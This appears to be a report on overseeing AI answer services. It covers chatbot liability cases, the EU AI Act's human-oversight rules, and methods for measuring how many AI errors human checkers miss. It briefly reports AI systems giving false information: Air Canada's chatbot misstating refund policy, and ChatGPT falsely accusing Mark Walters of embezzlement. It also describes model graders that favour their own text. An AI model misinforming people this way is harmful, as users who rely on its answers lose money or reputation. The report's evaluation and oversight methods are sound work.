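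Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not shown that it took any steps to make sure the chatbot was accurate. On reliance, Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have followed the link. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

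Document assistants that leave users to check the links, as GOV.UK Chat does, rely on much the same defence. On Rivers's reasoning, providing links doesn't shift responsibility to the user.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada submitted so little evidence that a better-prepared company might do better. The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used, but the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot probably didn't use a modern language model.

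Courts have since ruled both for and against companies over automated statements. Two weeks after Moffatt, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information website responsible for falsely reporting that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. Software had assigned the notice to the wrong company, and the court didn't accept automation as an excuse.

In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings about errors and to the journalist's disbelief of the claim. But the German and American disputes both concerned harm to a third party's reputation, and a customer who acts on a company's answer about its own prices is in a much stronger position than Walters was.

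A warning beside an answer could still affect whether relying on it was reasonable. CataractBot's question mark applies to one reply, so it is more informative than a general notice that AI makes mistakes. The green tick, by contrast, gives a patient good reason to act on the answer, and the hospital would find it hard to argue otherwise.

The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so people injured by a defect can claim without proving negligence. No rule settles whether a wrong answer is a defect. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company could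 make the same argument about an assistant's answer, though the argument would be weaker if the software's whole purpose were to give advice.

### Which services fall under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

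Most document assistants are not high-risk. The category depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so the same software can fall inside it or outside it:

| Use | High-risk? | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions about refunds | No | – |
| Finding facts in office documents | No | – |
| Explaining benefit rules to the public | Usually not | – |
| Judging for a public authority whether someone qualifies for a benefit | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
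| Researching the law for a judge | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Researching the law for an advice charity | Usually not | – |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Inferring a caller's anger from their voice | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Giving medical advice as a device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |

Caddy, GOV.UK Chat and CataractBot run in Britain and India, where the Act does not normally apply. A European equivalent of Caddy would probably not count as high-risk, because charity advisers help clients understand the rules but do not decide their claims. If a benefits office used the same tool to draft its decisions, the tool would probably have to comply with Article 14.

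CataractBot is harder to classify. Giving patients the hospital's opening hours is not a medical purpose, but the software may well be a medical device if it tells a patient whether a painful eye can wait until morning. Its classification then depends on whether that device needs an outside assessment.

The Act's entry on emotion recognition affects live takeover. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. Software that detects frustration from a caller's tone is therefore high-risk, but software that detects it only from typed words is not, even if both are used only to bring in an operator sooner.

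Even a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if the AI does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A tool that finds the relevant rule for a benefits officer might qualify for this exception, but one that recommends refusing the claim probably wouldn't. Systems that profile people never qualify. A provider who relies on the exception must document the reasons before releasing the system. The Commission has been preparing examples of uses that are and aren't high-risk, and Salgado Areias and de Sousa Costa (2026), in *Classification of high risk AI systems*, report that consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026.

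The dates in the table reflect a recent delay. The duties for most high-risk uses were to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties by 16 months, and those for regulated products such as medical devices by a year. The rules cover systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the underlying language model might be such a change. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

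The Act requires much less of assistants outside the high-risk category. The same regulation softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organisations now have to take measures that support this understanding.

Some of these services also fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions with serious effects on a person if software alone makes them. The rule can still apply when an operator is involved. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself such a decision where a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply if an operator approves nearly every refusal an AI drafts. In their guidance, European data protection authorities ask for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

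### What the person has to know

None of these rules requires the person's answer to be right. Under AB 1609, a customer service agent is any natural person who provides customer service for the business. The agent doesn't have to know the subject, have the power to grant a refund or see what the chatbot said. The agent can also read out a draft by the same AI. The business meets the time limit even if a Californian customer waits 14 minutes and then hears the chatbot's wrong answer again from a person.

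The European directive on financial contracts comes closer to setting a standard. The firm's explanations must let consumers judge whether the contract suits their needs and finances, so a person who can't explain the product would not be enough. The directive sets no limit on how often those explanations may be wrong. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their overseers to be competent, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A hospital could train its doctors about automation bias and give them full authority to reject drafts, and they could still miss two-thirds of the errors.

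Negligence law partly fills this gap, since a company must take reasonable care over its employees' answers as well as its chatbot's. But people can use it only after they have lost money or come to harm, and only if they can prove what the company told them and think the claim is worth pursuing. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and it still took more than a year to recover about C$800.

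## How to tell whether the service works

The law rarely specifies how often a service may be wrong, so each organisation has to find its own error rate. Most already collect figures that seem to show quality, but several of these can improve while the answers get worse.

### What the usual figures count

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions in a week. The AI answers 700 without a handoff and passes 300 to operators, but in 60 of those 300 cases the user leaves before an operator is free.

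A service that answers 700 of 1,000 questions has 70% coverage. It could raise that to 100% by never abstaining, so coverage means little without the error rate among the 700 answers.

The deflection rate is the share of questions that never reach a person, here 760 of 1,000, or 76%. If the queue slows and 120 users leave instead of 60, the rate rises to 82%, although the AI has not improved. Hiding the button that calls a person also raises the rate.

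Resolution is the number of questions the service settled, which is hard to observe. Many services count a question as resolved if the user doesn't come back within a week. But if the service wrongly tells a user that they owe no capital gains tax, they have no reason to come back until the tax authority writes to them. It is safer to contact a random sample of users some weeks later, including those who left the queue, and ask what happened.

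Time to the final answer should include the wait for the last check or correction, which makes it hours rather than seconds for CataractBot. Average times also leave out questions that nobody answered, such as the 245 on which ASHABot's supervisors never reached consensus. The share of all questions that get a final answer within a day accounts for them.

User satisfaction surveys are good evidence about tone and waiting times, but weak evidence about correctness. People ask because they don't know the answer, and they usually rate the reply before they have acted on it. Users who gave up seldom fill in the survey.

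### Errors behind a high approval rate

The approval rate rises when drafts get better, but also when operators stop reading them, so you need the detection rate to tell these causes apart.

Suppose operators correct 6% of drafts and approve the other 94%. If they notice 40% of wrong drafts, that 6% is only two-fifths of the errors:

wrong drafts = corrections / detection rate = 6% / 0.4 = 15%

The remaining 9% went out wrong, with an operator's approval. The same approval rate of 94% can hide very different results:

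| Detection rate | Drafts that were wrong | Wrong answers sent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 4% |
| 40% | 15% | 9% |
| 20% | 30% | 24% |

Now suppose 15% of the drafts are still wrong, but operators get tired and notice only 20% of the errors. Corrections fall from 6% to 3%, and approval rises from 94% to 97%. A manager would see an improvement, even though the share of sent answers that are wrong has risen from 9% to 12%.

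The calculation assumes that every correction fixed a real error. If a third of them only changed the wording or replaced one doctor's preference with another's, then doctors fixed real errors in only 4% of drafts. That would mean 10% of drafts were wrong and 6% were sent out uncorrected. Somebody therefore has to sort a sample of corrections into real fixes and matters of taste.

Planting known errors in drafts, as in the experiment with primary care doctors, can help estimate the detection rate. If operators notice 40 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 31% and 50%. If they also correct 6% of all drafts, then probably between 6% and 13% of the answers sent are wrong. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, so it is best to use errors from past drafts. A test made of misspellings will overstate how well operators notice missing conditions.

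A blind second review can estimate how many errors operators miss without using invented ones. Another operator reviews the same original drafts without seeing what the first one decided. Suppose that in 1,000 drafts the first operator finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The first operator found 20 of the second's 50, a detection rate of 40%, so the estimated total is 60 / 0.4 = 150 errors. Together they found 90, so about 60 got past both. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

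This estimate assumes that the two operators miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same omissions, more than 60 errors got through. Giving the second operator more time and a different set of sources reduces this overlap.

A detection rate also depends on who is checking. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians' diagnoses stayed equally accurate when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. But the doctors in the planted-error experiment, who were also experienced, missed most of the errors, so expertise doesn't protect people on every task.

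Operators also may not maintain the rate they achieve with a good AI when the AI breaks down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI that malfunctioned more and more. The physicians' accuracy fell along with the AI's, even when they had to classify the sounds themselves first. It fell even where people could do better than the AI. This weakens the case for having operators answer before they see the draft, which worked in the earlier experiment on food decisions.

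### Auditing the answers nobody checked

The random sample that keeps the handoff threshold up to date can also be used to audit the 700 answers sent without human involvement. Corrections don't cover these answers, and users complain only about the mistakes they notice.

Even if an audit finds no serious errors, the service may still be making them. If 1% of answers contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an audit of 300 answers finds no serious errors, the true rate may still be about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. Lowering it to 0.1% requires checking 3,000 answers and finding no serious errors, which takes 250 hours of expert time at five minutes per answer. If the auditors notice only 80% of serious errors, the upper limit for a sample of 300 with no errors found rises to about 1.25%.

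A plain random sample also contains few questions on rare, dangerous topics. Suppose 500 of 10,000 unchecked answers concern dosage. A sample of 300 would include only about 15 of them. The service can instead draw 150 answers on dosage and 150 on everything else, then weight each group by its real share. If 12 of the dosage answers are wrong (8%) and three of the others (2%), the overall rate is:

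0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.3%

Without the weights, 15 errors in 300 would look like a 5% error rate. This design makes the figure for the other topics less precise, because it now rests on half as many answers. Those topics still need auditing, partly because the classifier will have missed some dosage questions.

Better statistical methods can reduce the marking people have to do but cannot eliminate it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives a lower bound on the human effort needed to control the error rate among the answers an AI sends.

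### People alone, AI alone and the two together

Judging the service requires the error rates of the operators alone, the AI alone, and the two together, but most evaluations leave one out. If the two together get 9% of answers wrong, that is an improvement over operators who get 12% wrong on their own. But if the AI alone would have got only 5% wrong, the operators are adding errors.

Testing only the AI can mislead. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* discusses a 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine* in which the AI performed very well alone, but people who used it made no better medical decisions and sometimes made worse ones. Comparing only people with and without the AI can't show whether people improve the AI's answers. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, AI drafts helped eye surgeons, who took 28 seconds on average to handle a draft and 52 to write an answer, and other doctors rated the edited drafts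 higher. But nobody rated the unedited drafts, so the study can't show whether the surgeons improved them.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

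The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, always with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

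In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an operator does with a draft. But about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. For tasks in which people created something, such as text, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not distinguishable from zero. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly involved AI that did not generate text.

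*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, and they may not be typical. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across studies, but it supports services where the AI finds the rule and the operator supplies the facts of the case.

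The typical experiment may also underestimate what people could learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that people and AI together did better where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Operators seldom get that feedback unless the service arranges it.

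### When the AI is better than its checker

A checker can turn right drafts into wrong ones as well as the reverse. Let a be the share of drafts that are right, d the detection rate, and f the share of right drafts that the operator spoils. If operators properly correct every error they notice, checking raises accuracy only if:

(1 − a) × d > a × f

As the AI's drafts become more accurate, operators can spoil a smaller share of the good ones before checking does net harm. If operators detect 40% of wrong drafts, they can spoil up to 7% of good drafts when 85% of drafts are right, but only 0.8% when 98% are right.

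One medical simulation suggests that doctors' edits can make an AI's diagnoses worse more often than they improve them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising doctors edited an AI's case notes in 60 scenarios. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. When other doctors had written the notes, edits improved the diagnoses in 20%. The effect was weaker for treatment plans. The supervisors also complained that they couldn't easily contact the patient, although being able to do so is one of their main advantages in a real clinic.

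Other trials find neither a gain nor a clear loss when a clinician works with the AI, compared with the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those using conventional resources scored 75% on diagnostic cases. Those working with an AI scored 82% or 85%, depending on who gave the first opinion. The AI alone scored 90%, not significantly different from the assisted groups. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, but the study was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction.

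Overall accuracy can rise even as people correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, panels of three people working unaided were right on 36.2% of the questions that a Gemini model got wrong. When the AI split each question into parts and filled in most of them, the panels were right on only 21.8% of those questions, although their overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. A service should therefore report operators' accuracy separately for right and wrong drafts. Even the best rules for sending each question to either people or the AI, depending on which seemed more reliable, averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that such routing added only 0.4 points, partly because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items.

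The most encouraging result comes from a Google DeepMind fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with an AI checker on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI checker was right on 87.7% of them and individual people on 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, raised it further to 91.3%.

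Adding the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or a confidence score made people follow its mistakes. Once people had more practice, showing them evidence no longer helped, and the fullest form of help lowered their accuracy, so an operator's screen that worked at launch may need changing a year later. The gains also relied on several people judging each sentence, which few services could afford.

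How people interact with the AI may also matter. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) estimated that talking with GPT-4o raised people's scores on multiple-choice questions by 24 percentage points, and people improved even on questions the AI could not solve. In a second dataset, people who received fixed advice with an explanation did worse than people without advice on every question the AI got wrong. A finished draft is closer to fixed advice, so it may be worth trying to let operators question the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams of people and AIs scored 81.7%, higher than the best AI on each team. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from what both AIs had proposed, so people contributed mainly by choosing between AI answers.

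A service can combine people's answers with the AI's instead of having a person approve a draft. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because they made different mistakes. The method needs a full human answer each time, so it suits only a service's most dangerous questions.

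People also still outperform AI on some tasks. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that assessed whether social science results could be reproduced, and teams with AI assistance did no better than those without it. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists rated summaries by other specialists above those of a RAG system. That system used older models, including GPT-4o, so the gap may have closed.

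Few of these experiments gave the person facts that the AI lacked. When operators have no such facts and the AI is already more accurate than they are, the evidence gives little reason to expect that routinely checking every draft will improve the answers.

### Letting a model mark the answers

Expert marking is slow, so many services have a language model grade answers. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a common method. The model receives the question, a reference answer and the service's answer, and gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for a full match. It then grades again with the two answers in the opposite order, because order can affect the grade. The software divides each grade by four and averages the results, so grades of 4 and 2 give 0.75.

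A good model grader can agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. In *QuArch* (2025), 11 specialists graded 925 answers on computer architecture. A Claude model matched their consensus 89.4% of the time, and the specialists agreed among themselves on 90.9%. *PRBench* (2025) tested three models as graders on professional questions and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of the models reached 0.60 with experts, while two experts reached 0.59 with each other. The third model reached 0.54, so the choice of grader matters.

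A grader can agree with an expert on most answers and still make all its errors in one direction. In *ECG-LLM* (2025), a grader and an expert agreed on 80% of answers about electrocardiograms. The expert accepted every answer the grader had marked right, and nearly half of those it had marked wrong. A service relying on that grader would report almost twice its real error rate.

Language models can be unreliable graders of legal reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the automatic grades for their written judgments differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. Some judgments looked professional enough to fool a non-expert. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists further faults in automatic graders, including a preference for text the grader itself wrote. Repeating the grading doesn't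 expose these faults, since a grader can be highly consistent and still agree poorly with people.

Training a model on local examples can make it much more accurate. Seegmiller and colleagues needed a model to recognise when a draft and a clinician's reply had the same content. An untrained Llama model was right in 17% of cases, and in 63% after seeing five examples. Training on 450 labelled samples raised this to 96%.

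Experts can also correct a model grader's estimate of the error rate by checking a sample of the answers. Suppose the model marks 800 of 1,000 answers right and 200 wrong, and experts then check 100 from each group. If they find 2 errors among the answers marked right and 50 among those marked wrong, the estimated error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%, compared with the grader's 20%. The experts have to sample both groups because the answers marked right may contain the most convincing mistakes.

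### A minimal evaluation plan

A new service could start with these steps:

1. **Compare three versions before launch.** Collect 300 real questions and have operators answer them alone, the AI answer them alone, and operators check the AI's drafts. No operator should see the same question twice. Experts mark all 900 answers without knowing where they came from. Differences below about five percentage points will be hard to tell from chance.
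2. **Fix an acceptable loss in advance.** *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), from the team behind Caddy, suggests testing whether a faster tool is no worse than the existing process by more than a set margin. If both are right about 90% of the time, a margin of five points takes roughly 450 marked answers per group, and three points takes more than 1,200.
3. **Introduce the service team by team, in random order.** Teams still waiting serve as the comparison. Randomising individuals is risky, since i.AI found people in control groups borrowing colleagues' laptops to use the tool. Keep one version of the software frozen for the trial, and compare resolved questions, staff time and running costs.
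4. **Measure detection.** Plant errors in one checked draft in 20 until there are 100 results, and have a second operator check some real drafts blind.
5. **Audit 300 unchecked answers a month.** Take half from high-risk topics and reweight the results. At five minutes each this costs 25 hours. A small service could mark 60 a month and pool five months, provided the system hasn't changed in between.
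6. **Repeat the test after every major change.** Run the 300 questions again when the model, the instructions or many of the documents change, and add questions that the audits showed to be difficult. Before launch, managers should also set the rate of serious errors at which the AI must stop sending answers on a topic without a person.
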